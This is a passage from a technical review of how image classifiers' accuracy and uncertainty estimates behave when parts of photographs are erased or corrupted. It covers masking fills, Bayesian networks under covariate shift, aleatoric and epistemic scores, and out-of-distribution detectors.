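These accuracy figures don't show whether stated probabilities are reliable. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, tested this directly. They erased different shares of ImageNet photographs and measured

$$\text{CE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid f(X))\,\|\,f(X)\big)\Big],$$

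the average divergence between the network's output $f(X)$ and the true class frequencies among images that receive that output. Zero is perfect. The table averages this error over the erased shares for fills of zeros and blur. (A zero means black in raw pixel values but average grey after the usual standardisation, so "zero fill" is an ambiguous name.) SigLIP is a vision-language model, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes.

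| Network | Blur | Zeros | Zeros, one temperature from clean images | Zeros, a temperature for each erased share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.247 | 0.224 | 0.060 | 0.009 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.035 | 0.163 | 0.097 | 0.006 |
| Vision transformer | 0.014 | 0.094 | 0.117 | 0.005 |
| SigLIP | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.045 | 0.013 |

For three of the four networks, the error was roughly three to seven times as large with zeros as with blur. ResNet50 is the exception. Its error under zeros was largest when little of the image was missing, and a temperature fitted to clean images removed most of it. Much of that error therefore probably had nothing to do with the fill. The measure also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it isn't enough on its own to confirm that holes make networks too confident.

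For the simple correction in the last column, Decker and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each range of the share of the image erased, using 200 labelled photographs with ten damaged versions at each level. This requires knowing in advance what fills the erased region, and knowing how much of each image is missing. The correction also leaves the labels unchanged, so a flatworm labelled as a crossword keeps that label with a more suitable confidence.

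Sridhar and colleagues use a more flexible correction that can change the predicted label. They replace the raw scores $z$ with $Wz + b$, choosing the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that predictions on erased images match the network's predictions on the intact ones. The training objective rewards accurate probabilities, so if many different intact images could lead to the same scores, the best correction spreads its probability over their labels. Because the correction uses only the scores, it can't recover details of the visible pixels that the network has lost.

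### Leaving the hole out

A vision transformer can avoid the fill because each token includes a code for its patch's position, and the later layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues removed the tokens for the erased patches before those layers and left the position codes of the others unchanged. The network could still infer the shape of the hole from the missing positions, but only at the resolution of whole patches.

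Their transformer, a ViT-S, kept most of its original predictions even after losing large parts of the image. This does not show that its uncertainty was appropriate, because dropping tokens does not by itself average over possible completions. The transformer's design also explains part of its advantage over the ResNet. When the team painted patches black for the ViT-S too, it still showed much less bias than the ResNet did, though more than when they dropped the tokens.

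*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* develops a counterpart for convolutional networks, called layer masking. At each layer, it works as follows:

1. Erase the values at hidden positions.
2. Fill a narrow band just inside the hole with averages of neighbouring visible values, so that the filters don't react to an artificial edge.
3. Apply the layer's filters.
4. Mark an output position as visible if any of its inputs was visible, and pass this updated mask to the next layer.

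Near the end, the network averages only over the visible positions. Replacing the band with zeros removes almost all of its advantage over a grey fill. Averaged over several kinds of mask, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.560 with the band, 0.450 with zeros and 0.440 with a grey fill.

Both methods remove the missing region from the start. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, give a reason to think that removing it later would be less effective. They used photographs of birds and cars in which the background, or an object beside a car, served as a misleading cue. For each one, they made a matching picture without the cue and ran both through the same network. At a chosen layer $l$, they replaced the original's internal values at the cue's location with those from the matching picture. They then measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

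$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l^{\text{replaced}}}{z(x) - z(x^{\text{without cue}})},$$

where $z$ is the score of the class predicted for the original picture. A value of 1 means that the replacement had the same effect as removing the cue from the picture, and 0 means it had none.

In 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset and network, $W_l$ fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three layers in a row. The drop typically began around 60% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations, so changing the original location made little difference. Replacing a wider area delayed the drop but didn't prevent it.

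According to the paper's subtitle, classifiers keep using visual cues after they are removed. This is easy to misread, because Wang and Lu removed the cue partway through processing, after the network had already received it. A network given an already erased photograph never receives the erased pixels, so it can't keep using them. Wang and Lu also avoided black and blurred fills in their main tests because these would introduce artificial inputs, so their results don't show which fill is best.

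### Networks that tolerate grey

Some convolutional networks are not badly affected by a plain fill. The table gives areas under the accuracy curve from *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured as patches are removed in random order. "Augmented" means the network's training included altered images, some with grey regions.

| Network | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
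|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| DenseNet | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.477 |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| EfficientNet, augmented | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.561 |
| MobileNet-v3, augmented | 0.272 | 0.621 | 0.605 |

Augmentation raises the ResNet-50's figure for grey from 0.240 to 0.723, so missingness bias is not inherent to convolutional networks. In EfficientNet and MobileNet, though, tolerance of grey hardly extends to black. They seem to have learned to ignore grey regions but not erased regions in general. Jain and colleagues also reduced the bias by retraining their ResNet with half of its patches black, so tolerance of a fill depends heavily on what training included.

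A network that tolerates the fill colour can still use the outline of the erased region. The same paper tested this by cutting each object-shaped mask into quarters and moving each quarter to the opposite corner of the image. This keeps the colour and total area but destroys the outline, although it also uncovers parts of the object. On average, an ordinary ResNet-50 with layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the intact outline and the highest with the rearranged one, which suggests that it relied least on the outline. The augmented ResNet-50 still appeared to use the outlines of sunglasses and megaliths under black and grey fills. Relying on the outline would be a mistake if the hole came from something unrelated to the object, such as a smear on the lens.

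Each result holds for a particular kind of erasure:

| Work | What is missing | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Patches and irregular segments of photographs | Black, other colours, noise, blur or dropped tokens |
| Agarwal and Nguyen | Mainly whole birds, along their outlines | Grey, noise, blur or reconstruction |
| *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* | Patches, segments and whole objects | Black, grey or layer masking |
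| Decker and colleagues | Varying shares of photographs | Zeros or blur |
| Sridhar and colleagues | Random patches of medical images | Mainly black |
| Wang and Lu | Backgrounds and accompanying objects | Mainly other real backgrounds |

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which pixels they had removed. But with mud on a camera lens, another program would have to find the affected pixels before a transformer could drop the right tokens or a convolutional network could apply layer masking. If that program misses some of the muddy pixels, the classifier will treat those pixels as part of the scene.

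## Do Bayesian methods become more uncertain, and for the right reason?

If a classifier's uncertainty rose whenever something unfamiliar appeared, it would not need a separate program to detect mud on the lens. Bayesian neural networks seem well suited to this. They average predictions over many settings of the weights drawn from the posterior, which combines the fit to the training images with a prior, the distribution assumed for the weights before training. Some weights don't affect predictions on the training images, so their values can differ between settings. If those weights affect predictions on a damaged image, the settings should give conflicting predictions, and mutual information, which measures their disagreement, should rise.

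Damage can make predictions depend on weights that the training data left undetermined. The resulting disagreement among the averaged models depends on what fills the damaged region, and the fill is a poor guide to how much evidence is missing. This disagreement can also make the averaged prediction much less accurate.

### A better posterior and a worse classifier

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose weights came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an unusually faithful way of sampling the posterior. Each sample comes from a long path through the space of possible weights, guided by the gradient of the posterior over the whole training set. This can take an enormous amount of computation. In *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wang and Aitchison (2022) note that one sample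 for a residual network on CIFAR-10 took an hour on a cluster of 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

The main comparison was with a single network trained in the ordinary way. Such training searches for the weights with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, this means adding a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay.

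On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the single network. On the most strongly pixelated photographs, the Bayesian network classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the single network, although the objects were still clearly recognisable.

Smaller networks trained on handwritten digits had similar problems. When Izmailov and colleagues added fog or brightened the images, one convolutional Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. The Bayesian networks did much better on rotated, shifted and resized digits. Poor sampling doesn't explain the failures. For a fully connected network, in which every pixel feeds every unit of the first layer, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,200 raised accuracy on brightened digits only from 22.3% to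 23.4%.

### Weights that training leaves alone

Some pixels near the edges of MNIST images are black in every training example. Izmailov and colleagues call them dead pixels and use them to explain the failure. In a fully connected network, unit $j$ of the first layer computes

$$z_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i x_i\, w_{ij} + b_j\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $w_{ij}$ and $b_j$ are weights, and $\phi$ is the activation function. If pixel $i$ is always zero, training always multiplies $w_{ij}$ by zero, so the probability of the training labels doesn't depend on it. Suppose the prior also treats $w_{ij}$ as independent of the other weights, written $W_{\text{rest}}$. Bayes' rule then gives

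$$p(W \mid D) \;\propto\; \underbrace{p(D \mid W_{\text{rest}})\; p(W_{\text{rest}})}_{\text{no } w_{ij}}\;\; p(w_{ij}) .$$

The posterior for $w_{ij}$ is therefore the same as its prior, however many clean digits the training set contains. Each posterior sample gives this weight a random value from the prior, whereas weight decay sets it to zero in the MAP solution.

Suppose a square now covers 25 dead pixels, with black stored as 0 and white as 1. If the square is white, it adds the sum of 25 random weights to each unit in the first layer. If the weights are independent with prior variance $\alpha^2$, this sum has mean zero and variance $25\alpha^2$. The table also gives standard deviations for $\alpha^2 = 0.01$, the value the team used for digits with a Gaussian prior.

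| Fill over 25 dead pixels | Variance added to each unit | Standard deviation for $\alpha^2 = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| White | $25\alpha^2$ | 0.50 |
| Mid-grey | $6.25\alpha^2$ | 0.25 |
| Random brightness between 0 and 1 | $8.33\alpha^2$ | 0.29 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |

None of these squares hides any evidence, because the pixels underneath were always black. A classifier that recognised the square as an artefact would give the same probabilities in all four cases. The Bayesian network's probabilities change in three of them, most of all with the white square.

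By contrast, when a black strip hides the top bar of a 7, every setting of the weights predicts a 1, because black is a familiar value for those pixels and activates no undetermined weights. The disagreement in this example therefore depends on how bright the fill is in pixels that never mattered, and there is none when the erasure changes the digit.

### Why the random terms don't average out

In a linear model, the extra random term has the desired effect. Izmailov and colleagues work this out for Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. The white square changes the prediction by a random amount with mean zero, so the average prediction stays the same while the variance grows by $25\alpha^2$.

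Two-class logistic regression behaves in much the same way. Suppose the visible pixels give a score of 3, which is a probability of 95%, and the prior variance is 1. The square adds a random term with a standard deviation of 5 to the score. Averaging over the posterior lowers the probability to about 71% but doesn't change the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

A deep network puts each sum through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so positive and negative random terms no longer cancel. If a unit's sum would otherwise be zero, a random term with standard deviation $s$ gives it an average output of about $0.4s$. Later layers then receive values they rarely or never received in training, which can change the predicted class.

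The paper proves that the averaged output generally depends on the brightness of a dead pixel, while the MAP network's output does not. If the pixel is bright enough, the class predicted by a given weight setting no longer depends on the rest of the image. The proof assumes that the other weights are bounded and that the random input clearly favours one class. Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so a white square may have a less drastic effect.

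### From dead pixels to unusual patches

The same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear equation, such as

$$\sum_i c_i x_i = c_0 \quad \text{for every training image.}$$

For instance, if two neighbouring pixels are always equally bright, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. The difference keeps its prior distribution, and it affects predictions once damage makes one pixel brighter than the other.

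Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the images vary least and the 50 in which they vary most. Noise along the low-variation directions hurt the Bayesian average but had little effect on the MAP network. Both were similarly robust to noise along the high-variation directions.

The size of the training set matters too, because a smaller set leaves more directions undetermined. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network got 53.4% of ordinary test digits right, compared with 66.4% for the MAP network. With 1,000, the Bayesian network got 90.3% right and the MAP network 90.2%.

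Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position, so no weight belongs to one particular pixel, and a dead corner pixel doesn't necessarily cause problems. Equations of this kind matter only if they hold within the small patches that a filter covers. Noise breaks these local patterns but shifting a digit leaves the patches unchanged, which fits the finding that the Bayesian networks handled shifted digits much better than noisy ones.

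The argument implies that a convolutional Bayesian network should react more strongly to a square of random noise in a photograph than to a plain grey square, even though both hide the same pixels. Every patch inside the grey square is flat, and photographs contain many nearly flat patches, such as clear sky, so only patches that straddle the square's edge are likely to be unusual. Random noise breaks the local patterns throughout the square. The paper's experiments don't include this comparison, so it remains a prediction.

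Digits may behave differently, because pen strokes are thin and large bright areas are rare. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel in a patch changes the filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights. The paper uses this to explain why fog and extra brightness did so much harm. A large white block could have a similar effect inside the block.

### How ensembles and cheaper approximations escape

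Deep ensembles largely avoid the problem because each member is close to a MAP solution. Weight decay shrinks the weights that the training data leave undetermined, so a white square over dead pixels has almost no effect on any member. Monte Carlo dropout benefits in the same way because it switches off parts of a single network whose weights are already near a MAP solution.

Small starting weights also help. Without weight decay, a weight attached to a dead pixel keeps its initial value. A white square over 25 dead pixels then adds a random term with a standard deviation of about 0.003 if the initial values are uniform between $-0.001$ and $0.001$, or 2.9 if they are uniform between $-1$ and $1$. Izmailov and colleagues found that smaller initial values made single networks more robust to most kinds of corruption.

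Variational inference is a cheaper Bayesian method that fits a simple distribution to the posterior. Its mean-field version treats all weights as independent. It can therefore reproduce the random weights of dead pixels but not those that arise from more general equations between pixels. In the paper's test on digits with a fully connected network, it was considerably more robust than the more faithful sampling:

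| Damage | Single network | Mean-field variational inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

So the good results for ensembles and dropout in Ovadia and colleagues' tests are not evidence that a more exact posterior would do even better. Ignoring the dead pixels also has a drawback. If all members of an ensemble ignore them, the predictions are the same with or without the white square, so their disagreement can't be used to detect the square. That is ideal if the square is irrelevant dirt, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know that the lens needs cleaning.

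### Changing the prior

Another remedy is to tell the Bayesian network in advance that directions without variation probably don't matter. The prior that Izmailov and colleagues propose, called EmpCov, gives the first-layer weights the distribution

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. In a direction where the training images never vary, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing and the prior variance is only $\epsilon$. The white square over 25 dead pixels then adds a variance of $25\epsilon$. For convolutional networks, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of small patches.

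The EmpCov prior raised the accuracy of a convolutional Bayesian network from 32.7% to 58.3% on digits with Gaussian noise, and from 90.7% to 96.5% on digits with impulse noise. It hardly helped with fog or brightness and made results on stripes slightly worse. A second prior, which keeps the sum of each filter's weights close to zero, greatly improved accuracy under fog and brightness but not under Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network with the EmpCov prior still did worse than a single network when the contrast changed.

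EmpCov can also reduce accuracy when a useful cue disappears. In one test, ten pixels in each training digit revealed its class, but the test digits lacked this signal. A fully connected Bayesian network was 87.0% accurate with EmpCov, compared with 90.8% with the standard prior. The ten pixels varied a lot in training, so EmpCov allowed them large weights. Erasing a cue from a photograph could cause a similar failure, because EmpCov protects against unfamiliar values but not against the loss of familiar ones.

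Wang and Aitchison leave the prior alone and correct the test images instead. Their method, ShiftMatch, can reuse weight samples that others have already computed. It takes the values $H$ that a batch of damaged images produces at each layer and adjusts them to have the same mean and covariance as the values from training images:

$$H_{\text{new}} = (H - M_{\text{test}})\;\Sigma_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\;\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{1/2} + M_{\text{train}} .$$

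Here $M$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the values in each set. On CIFAR-10-C, ShiftMatch improved Bayesian networks by 24.6% and ensembles by 12.4%. Bayesian networks with ShiftMatch outperformed plain ensembles, but the comparison favours the Bayesian networks because ShiftMatch uses a batch of damaged test images and the plain ensembles did not.

The correction works especially well for damage such as Gaussian blur, which changes the relation between neighbouring pixels in a regular way and which ShiftMatch can remove perfectly. An erased region is harder to correct because its content is gone. Suppose every image in the batch has the same grey square, and a simplified version of the method adjusts each pixel separately. Every pixel inside the square equals its average over the batch, so $H - M_{\text{test}}$ is zero and the output is the training mean. Filling the square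 with the mean may well improve accuracy, but it can also make a classifier too confident, and it removes the sign that something is missing.

### Lost accuracy is not the same as disagreement

A Bayesian network that gets 44% of pixelated photographs right might still be useful if its uncertainty rose enough to warn the user. Accuracy alone can't show whether this happened. Suppose a network for digits has ten weight settings, each certain of its own answer:

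| Answers for one damaged digit | Averaged prediction | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are right | Right | 0 |
| Six are right, four give four different wrong digits | Right | 1.77 |
| Each gives a different digit | A ten-way tie | 3.32 |
| All ten give the same wrong digit | Wrong | 0 |

Networks can disagree more without becoming less accurate, or lose all their accuracy while agreeing completely. Izmailov and colleagues did not report mutual information, so their results don't show which of these happened. On CIFAR-10-C, the standard Bayesian networks had better calibration error and log-likelihood on average than a single network, but much worse than ensembles under heavy corruption. On the most strongly pixelated images and those with the most impulse noise, they were worse than the single network on both measures.

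These are bad results for a network whose confidence should at least reflect its accuracy. A network with 44% accuracy can still be perfectly calibrated if its confidence falls to match. This network's calibration error was higher than the single network's, so its confidence can't have matched its accuracy. Calibration error doesn't show the direction of the mismatch, so the network may have been overconfident or underconfident.

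The paper argues that a good measure of uncertainty shouldn't express near-total ignorance about a picture that is still easy to recognise, even if Bayesian networks only need to detect strange images and not classify them. This is fair for a system that has to classify the picture. But for monitoring a camera, strong disagreement about a recognisable but pixelated photograph would be a useful alarm.

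Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, measured both accuracy and the ability to detect damage. They trained three evidential networks on clean digits. Each network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, based here on how common similar inputs were in training. The method treats all mixtures of the three predictions as plausible, and this set of probability distributions is called a credal set. The lowest entropy in the set is the aleatoric score, and the difference between the highest and lowest entropy is the epistemic score.

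For comparison, Caprio and colleagues built a credal set from three Bayesian networks with mean-field variational inference. They damaged 2,000 test digits in three ways. The AUROC measures how well the epistemic score separates damaged digits from their clean originals:

| Damage | Evidential: accuracy | Evidential: AUROC | Bayesian: accuracy | Bayesian: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by three pixels | 61.7% | 0.925 | 59.7% | 0.875 |
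| Gaussian noise | 47.9% | 0.934 | 90.3% | 0.788 |
| Central square of six by six pixels | 74.8% | 0.814 | 71.5% | 0.756 |

The square covers less than 5% of the image, yet it lowered the evidential method's accuracy from 98.1% to 74.8%, presumably because the centre of a digit contains so many strokes. It was also the hardest of the three kinds of damage for both methods to detect. Damage that lowers accuracy more can be harder to detect, as the Bayesian results show most clearly. Noise lowered these networks' accuracy by about 7 percentage points and the square lowered it by about 26, but the noise was slightly easier to detect. A user who relied on the epistemic score would tend to get stronger warnings about the less harmful damage.

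The Bayesian networks' 90.3% under noise is compatible with the severe failures that Izmailov and colleagues found, because the noise was far weaker, with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 3, and mean-field inference avoids much of the problem.

### Is erasure aleatoric or epistemic?

If a grey strip hides the only difference between a 1 and a 7, further training can't recover the hidden pixels, so the uncertainty about the digit is aleatoric. But a network would learn the right response to grey strips by training on labelled digits that have them, so its uncertainty about that response is epistemic.

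Both arguments can be right about the same image, because they concern different questions. Which digit was it? Only the missing pixels would settle that. Which probabilities should the classifier output? More training data would settle that. Suppose two models trained on clean digits receive a digit with a grey strip. One gives the 7 a probability of 0.8, and the other gives it 0.2:

| Training | Probabilities of a 7 | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
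|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits only | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Clean digits and many with grey strips | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The total uncertainty is 1 bit both before and after the extra training. Part of it is epistemic before the training, so the aleatoric score is too low, but all of it is aleatoric afterwards.

This suggests that studies of occlusion should reach different conclusions depending on whether the training data contained it. In *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection*, an early test on pedestrians, Kraus and Dietmayer (2019) found mainly aleatoric uncertainty. They trained a network to draw boxes around people in street scenes and to output a variance for each box's position and size, which served as the aleatoric score. For the epistemic score, they ran the network 50 times on each image with dropout switched on and measured how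 much the boxes varied.

The detector uses nine preset box sizes. For seven of them, the correlation between the aleatoric variance of the box's width and how much of the person was hidden was between 0.25 and 0.50. For the other two, it was close to zero. The epistemic score did not correlate with occlusion.

Partly hidden pedestrians were common in the training data, and people had estimated the full extent of each hidden body. The network could therefore learn that such boxes are hard to guess, so in theory only aleatoric uncertainty should rise, as it did. The lack of an epistemic signal is weaker evidence, since dropout may not have produced enough variation. When the network judged whether an object was present, mutual information was highest at the centre of real objects and low over the background, so Kraus and Dietmayer rejected it as a practical measure of uncertainty for that judgement.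 Their results also concern the size of a box, whose uncertainty may not behave like the entropy of a class.

The more recent robotics study *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for epistemic uncertainty. It studied vision-language models that pick out the object a person has described, such as a bottle of disinfectant on a crowded table. Its method estimates uncertainty from outside the model, by looking up similar examples in a labelled collection and checking how often the model was right on them. Aleatoric uncertainty is high when there are many similar examples and the model was often wrong on them, and epistemic uncertainty is high when there are few similar examples.

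The epistemic score rose as the team blacked out more of the image, and it also rose with Gaussian noise, spelling mistakes and unusual wording. But the experiment kept the model's original predictions, made from undamaged inputs, and added the damage only when estimating uncertainty. The rise therefore shows that blackened images have fewer close matches in the collection, not that the vision-language model itself became less certain or more often wrong.

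| Study | Was this occlusion familiar? | What the epistemic score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus and Dietmayer | Yes, from training | Variation of the box between dropout runs | No correlation with occlusion |
| Zhang and colleagues | Probably not | Lack of similar labelled examples | Rises with occlusion |
| Caprio and colleagues | No | Entropy gap among three networks' predictions | AUROC of 0.81 for spotting occlusion |

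Familiarity would explain all three results, but the scores, tasks and models also differ, so the studies can't establish that it is the cause. A better test would train the same network with and without occluded images and compare both scores on the same test set.

### Can the two scores be separated?

The usual formulas link aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, although the names suggest independent measurements. Expected entropy (the aleatoric part) and mutual information (the epistemic part) add up to predictive entropy, which can't exceed 1 bit with two classes. If a hidden bar makes the right answer 50/50, the aleatoric part should already be 1 bit, so the epistemic part would have to be zero. Any disagreement about the grey strip must therefore lower the aleatoric score, as in the example with 0.8 and 0.2. With ten digits, the limit is higher but still applies.

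The method for robots has the same built-in link, using variance instead of entropy. Suppose the estimated chance that a prediction is right is 90%. The total variance is then $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the two scores must add up to this. A simplified version of the method, with a single unknown success rate and a weak prior, gives the following results:

| Similar examples (weighted) | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
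|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.086 |
| 2.7 | 0.019 | 0.071 |

The number of examples drops from 20 to 2.7 if damage increases the visual distance to all of them by 0.2, because Zhang and colleagues multiply each example's weight by $e^{-10d}$ for a distance $d$. The aleatoric score falls even though the examples haven't become more consistent. In practice, the estimated chance of being right would probably change too, so the total may not stay fixed.

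Two definitions can also divide the same predictions quite differently. Suppose one model outputs (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.5, 0.5):

| Definition | Aleatoric score (bits) | Epistemic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected entropy and mutual information | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Lowest entropy and entropy gap in the credal set | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Most of the uncertainty is aleatoric by the first definition, but slightly more than half is epistemic by the second. Caprio and colleagues caution that interpreting the size of the entropy gap requires considering how the credal set was formed, and they don't treat their scores as measurements of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

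In their Bayesian comparison, each of the three networks first averages its predictions over 20 samples of its weights, and the credal set contains only mixtures of the three averages. If a white square makes the samples within one network disagree, their average becomes flatter and its entropy rises. When this happens in all three networks, the lowest entropy in the credal set also rises, so the disagreement counts as aleatoric. The usual decomposition would count it as epistemic.

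The way a credal set is built can determine whether the epistemic score is useful. In a variant with a single network, Caprio and colleagues placed a range of plausible probabilities around each prediction and compared two rules for choosing the range's width, with the same predicted classes and uncertainty formula. With a width calibrated against the three-network version, the epistemic score separated errors from correct answers on clean digits with an AUROC of 0.945. With a width based on how much change a fixed set of labels could tolerate, the AUROC was 0.437, which is worse than chance. The second rule allows wider ranges when the network is more confident, so the score can be highest for the predictions most likely to be right.

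## Can detectors tell a corrupted image from an unfamiliar object?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors score how familiar each image is and flag those with the lowest scores. Most use a single trained classifier, so they need less computation than an ensemble. They are designed mainly to find new classes, but a damaged photograph of a known class can also get a low score. To separate the two, a detector must generally score a damaged photograph of a fox, if foxes were in the training data, above a sharp photograph of an animal that was not. Full-spectrum detection, which counts damaged images of known classes as in-distribution, tests whether detectors do this.

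### How detectors compute a score

The simplest detectors use the classifier's outputs. The standard baseline is confidence, also called maximum softmax probability, which depends only on the differences between the raw class scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The energy score also depends on their overall level:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} .$$

With two classes, raw scores of (8, 4) and (4, 0) both give a confidence of 98%, but the energy scores are 8.02 and 4.02. The energy score helps if unfamiliar objects produce weaker activations in a network, so that all its raw scores tend to be lower.

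Other detectors use features, the list of numbers $h$ that the network computes just before the class scores. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far these features are from the nearest class average $\mu_c$, allowing for the covariance $\Sigma$ of the training features:

$$M(x) = \min_c\; (h - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c) .$$

A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training image. Some methods combine features with class scores. ViM, for example, adds a penalty for the part of $h$ that lies outside the main directions of the training data. ReAct caps unusually large features before computing the energy score, and ASH removes most of the small ones.

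Generative detectors need no classifier. They learn the distribution of the training images and use the likelihood of a new image as its score.

A detector that relies on a single number can easily confuse a damaged image with an unfamiliar object. Many convolutional networks average their features across the whole image. Suppose a grey square covers half of a dog photograph and contributes nothing to that average, so the raw score for "dog" drops from 10 to 5 while the other 999 classes stay at 0. Confidence falls from 96% to 13%, and the energy score falls from 10.0 to 7.0. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal that looks a little like a dog could produce the same raw scores, and no detector that uses only those scores could tell the two pictures apart.

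### Damaged familiar objects against new ones

A fair test needs new objects whose photographs don't differ from the training images in other ways. In 2023, Yang and colleagues built such a collection, ImageNet-OOD, from the larger database that also supplied ImageNet's thousand classes. They removed all classes above or below a known class in the database's hierarchy, and all organisms, because the database categorises living things inconsistently. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person can distinguish from the known ones, which ruled out violas because they look like violins. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images of 637 new classes.

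They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs as percentages, so 50 is chance. The first two columns show how well the detectors separate images of known classes from the new objects. The last column shows how well they separate correctly classified ImageNet-C images from everything the network gets wrong, including all the new objects.

| Detector | Clean images against new objects | ImageNet-C against new objects | Failure detection with ImageNet-C |
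|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8 | 55.5 | 80.8 |
| Largest raw score | 80.5 | 52.3 | 76.9 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 75.5 |
| Largest cosine similarity | 80.7 | 55.4 | 73.5 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 70.7 |
| ASH | 79.5 | 51.5 | 67.7 |
| ReAct | 63.4 | 41.4 | 60.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 | 57.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 39.7 | 51.9 |

Corruption removed most of the detectors' ability to find new objects. On ImageNet-C, detection by confidence was barely better than chance, and four detectors did worse. The nearest-neighbour detector scored a damaged image of a known class as less familiar than a new object about 60% of the time.

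Confidence did much better at failure detection, with an AUROC of 80.8, because a low score for a misclassified, blurred image of a dog counts as a correct warning in that task.

The newer detectors also gained less than one point over confidence on clean images. On OpenImage-O, an older collection of new classes from a different source, ASH beat confidence by 5.5 points. That advantage may therefore have come from differences between the two sources of photographs, which ImageNet-OOD largely removes.

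The largest raw score was 0.7 points better than confidence at separating clean images from new objects, but 2.8 points worse at failure detection on the same images. It ranked the new objects almost exactly as confidence did. It separated them better because it gave higher scores to known-class images that the network had misclassified, which also made those errors harder to catch.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the shifted images were just further from the training set. They took images from ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, and used a separate network to measure each image's distance to its closest ImageNet photograph. At similar distances, the energy, ViM and ReAct detectors still flagged restyled known objects more readily than new ones.

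In one example, a photograph of an ostrich was zoomed in. The network still classified it correctly with 98% confidence, higher than its confidence on 95.3% of the new-object images. Energy, ViM and ReAct had each ranked the original photograph above more than 99% of those images, but they ranked the zoomed version above only 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4% of them, respectively.

The comparison with ImageNet-C has a weakness, because only the known-class images are corrupted. A program could score very well by counting every image with noise or blur as familiar, without recognising any objects. A high score therefore does not prove that a detector can identify known classes despite corruption.

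### What untrained networks flag

Yang and colleagues applied seven detectors to five ResNet-50 networks with random weights to find out how much of a score comes from image statistics alone. The networks had not been trained on any images, so no image could count as familiar, and a sound detector should perform at chance.

The detectors performed at about chance on the new objects, but they flagged severely blurred images as unfamiliar and rated severely noisy ones as more familiar than clean photographs. The scores must have depended on properties such as sharpness and contrast, which affect the outputs of even random filters.

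Noise may raise confidence and energy more than blur does because it tends to produce larger features, which a random final layer turns into more widely spread class scores. For example, a filter that subtracts one pixel's brightness from its neighbour's and replaces negative results with zero always outputs zero on a flat surface. On independent noise with standard deviation $s$, its average output is about $0.56s$.

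By this reasoning, an untrained network would give a low score to a photograph with a large grey square and a higher score if random noise filled the same square, although both hide the same pixels. Training changes these responses, so a working classifier may not show the same pattern. But the result means that a detector's response to an erased region is weak evidence that the network has detected missing content.

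### Full-spectrum results and newer methods

The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark tests a wider range of methods. For its full-spectrum test, Zhang and colleagues supplemented the clean ImageNet test images with 10,000 corrupted images from ImageNet-C, the restyled images of ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes. For most detectors, the AUROC against similar-looking new classes fell by over 10 points. This drop reflects the restyled and newer images as well as the corrupted ones.

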